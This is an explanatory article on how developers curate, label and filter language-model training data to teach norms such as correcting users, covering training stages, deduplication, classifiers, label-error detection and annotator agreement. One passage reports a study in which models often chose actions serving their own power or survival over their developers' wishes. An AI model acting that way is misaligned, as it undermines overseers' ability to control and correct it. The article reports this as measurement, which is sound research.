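# Curating, labelling and filtering training data to teach a language model norms

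## How training data shapes what a model does

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns almost everything it does, including grammar and manners, from the text its developers train it on. Data curation is the work of choosing that text. Developers collect, check and sort examples, discard some and write new ones. Much of this work is meant to make the model more capable, for example by improving its mathematics or removing garbled pages, but some is meant to shape its conduct, including whether it tells people things they would rather not hear.

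A norm is a rule of conduct that developers want a model to follow, such as telling users when they are wrong. OpenAI has a version of this rule in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the rule against lying can conflict with the rule to be warm, and that the company resolves the conflict by asking models to be polite without telling white lies. For example, if a user's business plan contains an arithmetic error, the model should kindly point it out.

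A model can follow a norm in some situations but not in others. Suppose that in every training conversation about correcting errors, the user gets a geography fact wrong and the answer corrects it. The resulting model may correct geography errors but still agree with a doctor who misremembers a dose, or build a spreadsheet on a user's false premise without pointing it out. A norm is reliable if the model still follows it in situations unlike those in its training. Reliability is hard to achieve because developers can inspect the situations they trained on but cannot list all the others.

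### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and the training examples look different in each stage. Few companies publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does, so its Olmo 3 models are a convenient example for seeing who or what chose the data.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, each example is a document, such as a web page, a scientific paper or a file of code. Software splits the document into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the token that came next in the document more probable. Formally, training minimises −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens of the text. This formula doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones. The model learns to continue a forum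 thread in which everybody flatters the poster just as it learns to continue one in which somebody corrects a mistake.

Automated rules selected most of these documents. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started from 252.6 billion web documents. Software dropped blocklisted sites, pages of the wrong length, repetitive pages and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored every page for quality, and the team repeated some of the best pages up to seven times. The team had trained the classifier to distinguish chat and question-and-answer text from ordinary web pages, so a page scored well if it resembled an answer to somebody's question. A few people chose those training examples, and their choice determined how the classifier scored billions of pages that nobody read.

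Midtraining comes next, and it still trains the model to predict the next token. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and the later stages, usually shorter than pretraining and with more specialised text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens. The team classes more than half of them as synthetic, meaning mostly that other models wrote or rewrote them. One model, for instance, turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions. To test a candidate source, the team mixed 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text, trained on the mixture, and compared the result with training on web text alone. They chose sources that raised scores in areas such as mathematics, code and question answering, but these scores are weak evidence of whether a model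 corrects its users.

The remaining stages, together called post-training, turn a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example is a conversation with an answer for the model to imitate. For example, a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the answer says that it is Canberra. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but the text now consistently shows an assistant responding to someone. InstructGPT, OpenAI's assistant model of 2022, learned from roughly 13,000 such demonstrations by human writers, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), while modern systems often use millions of examples that combine human and synthetic text. For Olmo 3, many of the prompts came from real users' chats and most of the answers came from models. Where an older dataset contained answers by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the team replaced them with answers by GPT-4.1.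 The new model therefore learns much of its behaviour from other models, which can include flattery if those models flatter users.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labelled. In the older method, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, people rank answers and a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings. The reward model's scores then guide further training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

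Ettinger and colleagues built these pairs for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 without comparing the answers. They took the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model about a fiftieth of that size, assuming that the larger model usually does better. When they fine-tuned a development model directly on the preferred answers, its average test score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Training it on the pairs instead raised the score to 72.9, so the model was learning from the difference between the answers. It also learns from consistent differences that the team doesn't want. Larger models write longer answers, for example, so preference training taught length along with quality. For the chat data of the non-reasoning version, the team had to discard pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens.

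In reinforcement learning (RL), an example is a prompt together with some means of scoring answers. The model writes a group of answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the better ones more probable. Olmo 3 measures how much better an answer is by its advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean score. Suppose the user makes a false claim, and two of the model's eight answers correct it while the other six agree. If the scorer gives the corrections a 1 and the others a 0, the mean is 0.25, so each correction gets an advantage of +0.75 and each agreeable answer gets −0.25. If all eight answers agree with the user, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this stage of training, RL reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes. RL therefore has no attempts to reinforce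 when earlier stages have left a norm out entirely.

People choose the prompts and scorers for reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 team used about 105,000 prompts for the reasoning version and 172,000 for the non-reasoning version. Programs checked the mathematics and ran the code, but open-ended chat has no such check, so another language model judged it. Whether the model is rewarded for correcting a user depends on what kinds of answers that judge tends to score highly, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that feedback from a model may inherit the model's biases.

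Not every developer runs all five stages in this order. *What Broke & Why* reports that pipelines for reasoning models and agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) often omit preference training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using SFT and RL to train a second copy of the pretrained model on data about the principles the model should follow, then merging what that copy had learned with the skills of a more general one.

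### How much of the data people can read

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a set of fairly small models from scratch to see how text about AI affects a model's behaviour. The table below shows the scale of their pipeline. Its last column is a rough calculation of how much one person could read in a month of full-time reading (160 hours), at 250 words a minute for documents, two minutes per conversation and three minutes per preference pair.

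| Stage | Amount of data | Share one reader covers in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 500 billion tokens | about 1 part in 156,000 |
| Midtraining | 50 billion tokens | about 1 part in 16,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.15 million conversations | about 1 in 450 |
| Preference training | 270,000 pairs | about 1 in 85 |

These numbers are modest compared with Olmo 3's pretraining mix, which is about twelve times larger, at 5.9 trillion tokens. Tice and colleagues also ran no RL, where the problem is different because the answers do not exist until the model writes them during training. The Olmo 3 reasoning models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens each.

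A well-funded company could afford to have people read every preference pair once, which would take about 85 readers a month of work each. But they would have to read the data again after each revision, and production teams keep revising their preference data. Pretraining data is far too large for people to read in full. In practice, people read a tiny share of the data at any stage, write rules based on what they saw, and use software to apply those rules to the rest.

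Even a small share of the training data can be worth reading. While preparing chat prompts for RL, the Olmo 3 team noticed a lot of role-play. The fictional character Natsuki appeared 1,284 times in one set of 57,819 samples. The team capped each character at ten appearances.

A label is a recorded judgement about a training example, such as "spam", "harmful" or "the first answer is better". An annotator is the person or model that assigns the label. A filter is any automatic procedure that decides which examples to remove. The Olmo 3 team used all three to find private information in 156 million PDF documents. Names and employers were not enough to identify a private document, because they also appear in research papers, which are meant to be published, unlike bank statements. Human annotators worked out which types of document people mean to publish, but applied that distinction themselves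 to at most a small fraction of the collection. One language model then labelled each document for sensitive information after reading its first page, a second labelled its type, and a set of rules combined the labels and removed 4.9% of the documents.

### What a curator can do with an example

Suppose the training data contains a chat log in which an assistant praises a user's business plan even though the plan's figures do not add up. A curator can handle the log in four ways.

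The first option is to keep the log, which is the default for any document nobody notices. A developer can also repeat a document to give it more weight. The alternative is to remove the log. Tice and colleagues wanted a model that had seen little discussion of AI, so they removed the 9.3% of pretraining data that their blocklist flagged and repeated remaining data to keep the total the same.

The curator can also leave the text alone and change its labels. A tag could mark the log as an example of flattery. In a preference pair, swapping which answer is labelled as better reverses the preference the model is trained on. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes large-scale tagging, in which language models scored web pages on five levels of risk.

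The curator can instead rewrite the example, in this case so that the assistant points out the mistake. The same project rewrote harmful pages to explain the potential harm, so that the history or science in them would not be lost. Redaction, which the Beam team used on some personal data, is a rewrite of a few words.

All four options start from existing text. If that text contains hardly any examples of assistants correcting users, a developer has little to keep and would gain little by deleting anything. The developer then needs a fifth option, adding new examples. Tice and colleagues had models write almost 15 million documents about AI systems facing hard choices. Adding the documents in which the AI chose well, at about 1% of the training text, improved their model's behavior more than filtering did.

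### Why developers do not just write the norm down

Teaching a model a rule through training data takes much more work than stating the rule in a sentence. Developers also state rules directly, in published documents like the Model Spec and in system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a user's conversation. But an instruction is more text for the model to read, and how the model responds to it depends on what the model learned in training.

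A model that has only been pretrained may well respond to the line "Tell users when they are wrong" by adding a second rule and a third, because such a line often continues that way on the web. Post-training has to teach the model to follow instructions. On tasks that involved following instructions, people preferred the fine-tuned InstructGPT models to much larger models that had only been given a prompt.

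Post-trained models follow instructions, but to different extents. Tice and colleagues gave several of them questions with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival at the expense of what its developers wanted. They then repeated the questions after telling each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. With this added sentence, Llama-2 7B, an older model from Meta, chose the self-serving action 19% of the time, down from 44%. The rate for one of the team's own models, trained on unfiltered text, only fell from 35% to 34%. Both models received the same sentence, so the difference must lie in the models themselves, which are products of their training.

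Even a model disposed to follow the sentence has to interpret it. It must determine whether "wrong" covers a contestable opinion, how sure it should be before it speaks up, and what to do if the user has asked only for a spelling check. OpenAI concedes that "be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure, so the Model Spec adds worked examples of difficult borderline cases. These help, but the model must interpret them too, using habits that came from its training data.

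The company also gives reasons why its models fall short of the document. Training cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for reasons its developers did not intend, and then behave differently when the situation changes. For example, a model trained to correct people only about capital cities may have learned to be candid or may just have learned the capitals, and its answers about capital cities would be the same in both cases.

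## What makes a training example bad, and how it is found

Developers often describe the examples they want to remove as "low-quality", but the term covers largely unrelated faults. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists factual errors, bad grammar and inconsistent formatting under this heading. These faults are not equally serious when the aim is to teach a norm. An answer that corrects a user's mistake but misspells a word still teaches the model to correct mistakes, while an elegant answer that agrees with the mistake teaches the model to go along with them.

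The table separates five faults. One example can have several of them.

| Fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False content | The text asserts something untrue | An answer gives Sydney as the capital of Australia |
| Wrong label | The recorded judgement does not fit the text | A label marks the flattering answer as better, although the instructions favoured candour |
| Harmful content | The text promotes or enables harm | A forum post urges its readers to starve themselves |
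| Worthless text | The text adds nothing useful to learn | Spam, or the thousandth copy of a cookie notice |
| Unsuited content | The example is sound but teaches something other than what the developer wants | Of two dangerous answers, a label correctly marks one as safer, in data meant to teach refusal |

Some faults depend on how the developer uses the example. The answer about Sydney is bad for SFT, because the model would learn to imitate it, but it works well as the rejected response in a preference pair.

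### Subject matter and intent

A history book may quote a hateful speech at length without promoting hatred. A filter that searches for slurs cannot distinguish the book from a website that endorses the speech.

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Towards Safer Pretraining* by labelling subject and intent separately. Their five subjects are hate and violence, ideological harm (such as disinformation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. For each subject, a page counts as safe if it has nothing to do with the subject, topical if it reports on or analyses it, and toxic if it promotes the harm. The history book is topical for hate and violence and safe for the other four.

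The team used GPT-4o to label three million web pages, a third of them from FineWeb, a cleaned-up selection of web text for pretraining. In FineWeb, 0.3% of pages were toxic in the hate and violence category, and 3.5% were topical. A filter that removed everything on the subject would therefore discard about twelve legitimate pages for every toxic one. A developer cannot avoid this if each page is labelled only "harmful" or "harmless".

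But intent is hard to label. On a test set labelled by two experts, GPT-4o flagged only 61% of the pages that were toxic for hate and violence, and 27% of the pages it flagged were not toxic. Mendu and colleagues attribute this mainly to pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them, as the history book does.

### Fluent mistakes and strange truths

A medical answer can be courteous and well organised but give the wrong dose. Nothing in its style reveals the error, so someone has to check the facts to find it. If a rater has given the answer full marks, its label is wrong too. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) found such errors in HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Some answers with the top rating cited sources that do not exist or gave wrong calendar dates. They suggest, as one plausible explanation, that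 raters favour fluent, well-formatted text.

A good example can also look bad. Suppose a user insists that Russia has more time zones than any other country, and the answer says that France has more because of its overseas territories. The answer contradicts the user and what most people would guess, but it is right. The example has none of the five faults, and a developer who wants a model to correct its users has good reason to keep it.

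Unsuited content is easy to overlook because every part of the example may be correct. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) wanted preference pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. They used GPT-4o mini to classify the answers in two popular datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because the label only meant that an answer was the safer of the two. In the part they used of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, which Kumar and colleagues explain by saying that rejection there reflected lower helpfulness. Many of these labels may have been right for the question the annotators were answering, but they were wrong for teaching a model to refuse, so the team kept only the pairs that fitted its purpose.

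### Provenance records

A developer has to know what question a label was meant to answer in order to notice that it answers the wrong one. A provenance record includes the instructions the labeller was given, along with where the example came from, who or what labelled it, and any changes made since.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) shows how much work missing documentation can cause. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as "letter" and "invoice". Its creators published no definitions of the categories, and nobody documented who had assigned the original labels. Larson and Leach therefore had to write definitions before they could call any label wrong. Scanned cheques, for example, appeared under both "budget" and "invoice". With no record of the original instructions, Larson and Leach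 guessed that cheques belonged in "budget", where they were more common, at 8.8% of the pages reviewed against 3.8% in "invoice".

### Duplicates and other worthless text

Exact copies are easy to find. Software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, for each document and deletes documents whose fingerprints match. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed 67% of the web documents that had survived earlier filtering in this way. Near-duplicates, such as one article on two sites with different headers, need a method that tolerates small differences. The usual one is MinHash, here with the settings of *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025):

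1. Software cuts each document into overlapping runs of five characters. The similarity of two documents, J, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs found in either.
2. It applies 112 hash functions, each of which turns every run into a number, and keeps the smallest number from each function. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability J, so these 112 numbers are a compact summary of the document.
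3. It divides the 112 numbers into 14 bands of eight. Only documents that match on a whole band go on to the next step.
4. It estimates J for those pairs from all 112 numbers, groups documents whose similarity is at least 0.8, and keeps one document from each group.

The third step avoids comparing every document with every other. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) gives the probability that two documents with similarity J match on at least one band as 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴. This is about 92% when J is 0.8 and about 5% when J is 0.5.

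MinHash compares wording, so it misses other kinds of repetition, such as a hundred rewordings of the same flattering reply. *INFUSER* (2026) used a version based on runs of 13 words and notes that it catches near-verbatim copies but not paraphrases.

A copied text can still be valuable, since people also copy what they find useful. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that documents with more copies tend to be slightly better. *FineWeb2* (2025) therefore keeps one document from each group of copies but records the group's size, so that developers can repeat some documents later. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a Portuguese collection, does something similar but caps the weight of documents from very large groups, because these are usually spam or boilerplate.

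Developers find much of the other worthless text with heuristics, which are simple rules about a document's surface features. The Olmo 3 rules removed documents with, for example, too many symbols, too few letters or common spam phrases. For scientific PDFs, the team also checked for documents that were more than 30% tables or 20% numbers. Such rules take little compute, and a person can read one and predict what it will remove. But they may remove a useful table of drug doses because it contains too many numbers, and they don't catch medical nonsense that is fluently written.

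### Quality classifiers

Quality classifiers, like the one used for Olmo 3, score documents by their resemblance to a reference set, which other developers have drawn from Wikipedia or books. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, in which software converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, the classifier learns from these lists, and developers keep the documents with the highest scores.

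An ideally trained classifier gives a document the score

s = p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(web)),

where the two terms are the probabilities of finding such a document in the reference set and on the ordinary web. A document four times as probable in the reference set scores 0.8. Truth does not appear in the formula, and neither does usefulness, except so far as the reference texts happen to be truer or more useful than the web.

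This kind of filtering does work for its usual purpose, since in most of the team's experiments, models trained on higher-scoring pages did better on a test of school science questions. But some models trained on the most strictly selected pages predicted the reference texts less well than a model trained on unfiltered pages. The score also rises when a page is unlike the ordinary web, so the selected pages need not resemble the reference set as a whole. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the score measures something close to similarity of style or subject.

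Other classifiers learn from ratings by a language model instead of a reference set. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three that are meant to find educational pages. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and preserve the information. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages failed the filter in their original form but passed after rewriting. Part of the problem was in the training labels. For 100 pages chosen because rewriting had changed their scores most, human ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's on a scale from 0 to 5.

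Filters that favour an encyclopedic tone may let through a wrong medical answer written in that tone. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such filters may remove good text in dialect or colloquial language. That could matter for teaching candour, because people often correct each other in informal writing.

### Confident learning

Confident learning is a method for finding wrong labels without any labels known to be correct. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start with cross-validation. They divide the dataset into four parts, train a model on three, and use it to predict the labels of the fourth. They repeat this for each part, so every example gets a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.

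The next step is to set a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability that the model assigns to that label across the examples that carry it. If an example's predicted probability for a label reaches that label's threshold, the method counts the example as truly belonging to that label. If the example reaches more than one threshold, the method chooses the label with the highest probability. If it reaches none, the method does not count it.

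Here is a small case with invented numbers, using labels for hate and violence.

| Page | Given label | Predicted topical | Predicted toxic | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry on a riot | topical | 0.90 | 0.10 | topical |
| News report of an assault | topical | 0.80 | 0.20 | topical |
| Study of extremist groups | topical | 0.85 | 0.15 | topical |
| Post urging readers to harass a family | topical | 0.05 | 0.95 | **toxic** |
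| Recruitment page for a violent group | toxic | 0.05 | 0.95 | toxic |
| Post praising a massacre | toxic | 0.10 | 0.90 | toxic |
| Satire of a racist politician | toxic | 0.55 | 0.45 | not counted |
| History chapter quoting a hateful speech | toxic | 0.90 | 0.10 | **topical** |

The threshold for "topical" is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.65, and the threshold for "toxic" is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.45 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.60. The method flags the two pages in bold because their counted labels differ from their given ones. A simple comparison would also have flagged the satire, whose most probable label is "topical". The method doesn't flag it because its probability of 0.55 is below the threshold, which makes it low for a topical page in this dataset.

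The method then estimates how many labels are wrong in total. It counted only three of the four pages labelled toxic, one of them as topical, so it applies that one-in-three error rate to all four and estimates 4 × 1/3 ≈ 1.33 errors. Adding the one error among the pages labelled topical gives 2.33 errors in eight labels, or about 29%.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) found that, on image datasets with known errors, 85% of the labels that confident learning flagged were wrong. The method's estimates of the error rate averaged 93% of the true value. But it also flagged 4.6% of the examples in a clean dataset.

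### Why unusual examples look wrong

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on an example's true class, but annotators' mistakes can also depend on the example's content. If annotators mark every page that contains a slur as toxic, the model learns this pattern from their labels. It then gives the history chapter a 0.9 probability of being toxic, so the method does not flag the wrong label. If one careful annotator has labelled a similar chapter as topical, the method flags that correct label instead.

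This happened in RVL-CDIP, where Larson and Leach had seven student volunteers check all 400,000 labels over about two years and found that about 10.5% were wrong. The errors followed a pattern, with memos making up 83.9% of the "letters" that the team moved to another category. Confident learning could not reliably find such errors, because a model trained on the labels assigned high probabilities to the mistaken ones. The collection also contains many copies of a placeholder page for images not available online, most of them labelled as advertisements. All 45 classifiers that the team trained on the original labels labelled every copy in the test set an advertisement, including the 11 that had other labels. A check based on those classifiers would have kept the mistaken advertisement labels and suggested the same label for the remaining copies.

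Quality classifiers and likelihood filters, which remove text to which a model assigns a low probability, can both reject correct examples. They measure how far an example departs from a pattern, and the pattern may be wrong. A model trained mostly on pages that name Russia as the country with the most time zones would assign a low probability to the correct answer, France.

Song and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by comparing each preference pair with its neighbours, the pairs with the most similar prompts. They measured how much the probability of the recorded label changed when the model first read a neighbouring pair with its label, and averaged this change over 15 neighbours. They flagged pairs whose average was unusually high or low for their neighbourhood. Some wrong labels looked ordinary until the model had read the neighbours, and filters that scored each pair alone missed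 over 99% of these labels.

A rare prompt has no close neighbours, so its label may look odd because the comparisons are off topic. The team therefore exempted the most isolated 1.5% of prompts from deletion. This kept few faulty prompts in the dataset. The audit confirmed faults in 1.8% of fully isolated prompts, against 1.7% of the whole dataset, so rarity was hardly any evidence of a fault. The method still wrongly flagged many of the other prompts. Deleting every flagged pair that was not exempt meant discarding 8,344 pairs, including 4,969 in which a language model had found no fault.

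### How many labels are wrong

Early work on label errors mostly concerned images, where the right label is often clear. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) compares the original and corrected labels of 30,908 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and finds that they differ for 8.09% of the images. For preference and safety data, the measured error rate depends much more on who checks the labels and what they ask.

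Song and colleagues, for example, had Gemini 3.1 Pro review randomly chosen pairs from HH-RLHF and found 14.9% at fault in the training set and 18.4% in the test set. Among the pairs their method had flagged, the figures were 32.4% and 31.5%. *RLTHF* (2025) instead compared the dataset's labels with a reward model's rankings, and 25% did not match. Reversing those labels produced a better model than leaving them alone, so the reversals probably corrected more mistakes than they introduced, though some of the original labels may have been right.

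Strong language models also disagree about individual labels. Gemini confirmed 191 errors among the flagged test pairs and their neighbours. When Song's team ran two other models as well, at least two of the three agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

Correcting labels in the training set slightly raised the trained model's agreement with the original test labels, from 68.45% to 68.96%. Some of those test labels were also wrong, which makes improvement harder to detect.

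Human audits of two newer safety datasets found lower error rates. For *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of images, requests and responses, checkers judged 94.3% of 4,500 items correct. But checking only a sample can underestimate the error rate. Larson and Leach first estimated the error rate in RVL-CDIP from 16,000 pages. Their later full review found a rate 0.9 percentage points higher, which is more than sampling error would explain. They suggest that some mistakes become apparent only across many documents.

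An audit that checks only the overall verdict on each example can also miss errors in the more detailed labels. *ATBench* (2026) contains 1,000 records of AI agents carrying out tasks, each labelled safe or unsafe. Five reviewers read all of them and changed that verdict in only five cases. But in the records still labelled unsafe, they corrected 165 labels describing where the risk came from, how the agent failed or what harm resulted. These errors affected 129 records, about one in eight of the dataset.

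## Labels, guidelines and agreement between annotators

Larson and Leach had to define the categories of the tobacco documents long after somebody had labelled the documents. Developers who commission new labels can first write an annotation guideline, in which they define each label and explain to annotators how to choose between labels.

### From guideline to dataset

OpenAI's guideline for InstructGPT is an early example, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes excerpts from it. OpenAI asked annotators to judge answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were, and gave examples of each. If a user asks why a politician went to jail when the politician never did, a truthful answer rejects the premise instead of calling the matter unclear.

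A guideline also needs a rule for conflicts between these qualities. In this one, truthfulness and harmlessness usually outweighed helpfulness. Annotators could still prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. But OpenAI used this version only for its final evaluations, and told annotators labelling the training data to put helpfulness first. If one answer was more helpful and the other more truthful, the pair could therefore get opposite labels under the two versions, so a provenance record should include the guideline version used for each label.

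The writers of a guideline may not notice gaps in their draft until somebody tries to apply it. Suppose the draft rule is to prefer the answer that corrects the user, and an annotator gets a request to check the spelling of an essay that contains a wrong date. The team has to decide whether an answer that fixes only the spelling is worse, and write the decision down. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), annotators worked through about 50 pilot items to expose such gaps. The team then revised the guideline before having five annotators label each item.

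New annotators often practise on items with trusted answers, called gold labels. If their answers don't match, the team can retrain them, but *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) recommends improving the guideline instead where possible. Developers also use gold labels to choose annotators. For InstructGPT, OpenAI looked for people who agreed with its researchers at least about 75% of the time. Without such selection, annotators and researchers can disagree often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project in which researchers comparing four answers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with their paid annotators only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task.

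Gold labels catch only the mistakes they test for. Ten researchers described their own annotation projects for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), and some warned that unrepresentative gold labels miss the same problems every time. For example, if no test question involves a spelling check, an annotator can pass and still get every such case wrong.

Several annotators then label each item. *Thomson* (2026) recommends that they work independently before any discussion, and that the team reconcile only selected items afterwards. Independent labels show where people read the guideline differently, before a confident colleague can persuade the others.

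Choosing the final label is called adjudication. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, a senior reviewer made the choice. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with doctoral training ranked research reports, discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle. Their agreement rose from 63% to about 85%. The rankings may not have become more accurate by the same amount, since people can also persuade each other of a mistake.

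If the same dispute keeps reaching the adjudicator, the guideline probably needs another rule. After adding the rule, the team has to relabel the earlier items it covers, or the model will learn both the old practice and the new one.

### Categories, ratings and pairs

The form of a label limits what an annotator can express.

| Form | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Category | "Harmful" | How harmful the answer is |
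| Rating | Helpfulness 3 out of 4 | Whether other annotators mean the same by a 3 |
| Preference pair | "The first answer is better" | Whether either answer is good enough |

Categories suit rules with a clear boundary, such as whether an answer reveals a home address. Ratings carry more information, but people use scales differently. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, combined the two by asking annotators how strongly they preferred one answer over another. Annotators from one company mostly reported clear preferences, while those from another, who handled the non-English conversations, mostly rated the answers as equal or nearly so. The team suggests that the companies may have trained people differently, or that the non-English prompts were easier.

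Annotators can agree more when they compare items directly than when they rate each one. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged images in both ways, and the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators were judging beauty, so this is only indirect evidence about comparing answers.

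When annotators compare two answers, the safer one can still be unsafe, as in PKU-SafeRLHF. If both answers flatter the user, annotators need a "neither" option, like the one Wang's team provided. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also recommends an "unsure" option, because a forced choice looks like a preference even when the annotator has none. If many annotators choose "unsure", the item or the guideline may be unclear.

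### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two annotators label 100 answers as harmful or harmless, with these results:

| | B: harmful | B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **A: harmful** | 5 | 5 |
| **A: harmless** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 answers. But each of them chose "harmless" 90% of the time, so they would often have agreed even if they had assigned their labels at random. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how far the observed agreement exceeds the expected agreement, as a share of the most by which it could:

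κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The value of 0.44 here is a reason for caution, because both annotators chose "harmful" for only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them called harmful.

The same problem appears in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), where people and a committee of three recent models looked for rule violations in 30 records of AI agents at work. The people and the committee agreed on 24 records (80%), but kappa was only 0.14. The committee found only one of the five violations that the people had found.

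Kappa depends on how common each label is. If the two annotators above had agreed on 45 harmful and 45 harmless answers and disagreed on the other ten, each labelling five of them harmful, their agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. Comparing kappas from datasets with different shares of harmful answers is therefore risky. Kappa also has no clear threshold for a good score, as Harvey and colleagues note.

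Filtering can raise kappa too. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, using a version that penalises large differences more heavily than small ones. Before calculating it, they kept only the three annotations of each pair that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three differed widely. For an older dataset from the same company, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.706 for helpfulness ratings after extensive quality checks, in a project that eventually excluded about half of all annotations. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) included that dataset's high-disagreement cases, inferred each annotator's preferences from the ratings, and found a kappa of 0.389. The three figures measure somewhat different things, but removing disagreements before calculating kappa makes annotators appear to agree more than they did.

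### Majority voting and the Dawid–Skene method

Majority voting keeps the label that most annotators chose. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With nine such annotators it would be right about 98% of the time.

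Voting counts every annotator equally, although one may be overcautious and another lax. The Dawid–Skene method instead estimates each annotator's error pattern. *AGORA* (2026) describes this pattern as a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the annotator is to choose each label, given the true label.

Here is an example with invented numbers. One answer in ten is harmful. Annotators A and B each flag 90% of the harmful answers but also 30% of the harmless ones. C flags 60% of the harmful answers and only 1% of the harmless ones. A and B call a certain answer harmful, and C calls it harmless. A majority vote would make it harmful, but the method compares two products:

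- If it is harmful: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 0.032
- If it is harmless: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.99 ≈ 0.080

The probability that the answer is harmful is 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.080), or about 29%, so the method sides with C.

Nobody knows the error rates at the start. The method finds them by repetition, which *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) sets out for two model annotators:

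1. Make a first guess at the true labels, for example by majority vote, or start from some gold labels.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the guesses to estimate that annotator's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to calculate new probabilities for the true labels.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when annotators seem to have consistent tendencies, such as always scoring too high, but notes that the method cannot represent some items being harder than others.

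### When annotators agree on a mistake

Voting reduces label noise, meaning mistakes that follow no pattern and tend to cancel out, but not annotator bias, meaning tendencies that consistently point the same way. If the three annotators above make the same mistakes on the same items, they always agree and kappa is 1, but their majority is still right only 80% of the time, the same as each of them alone.

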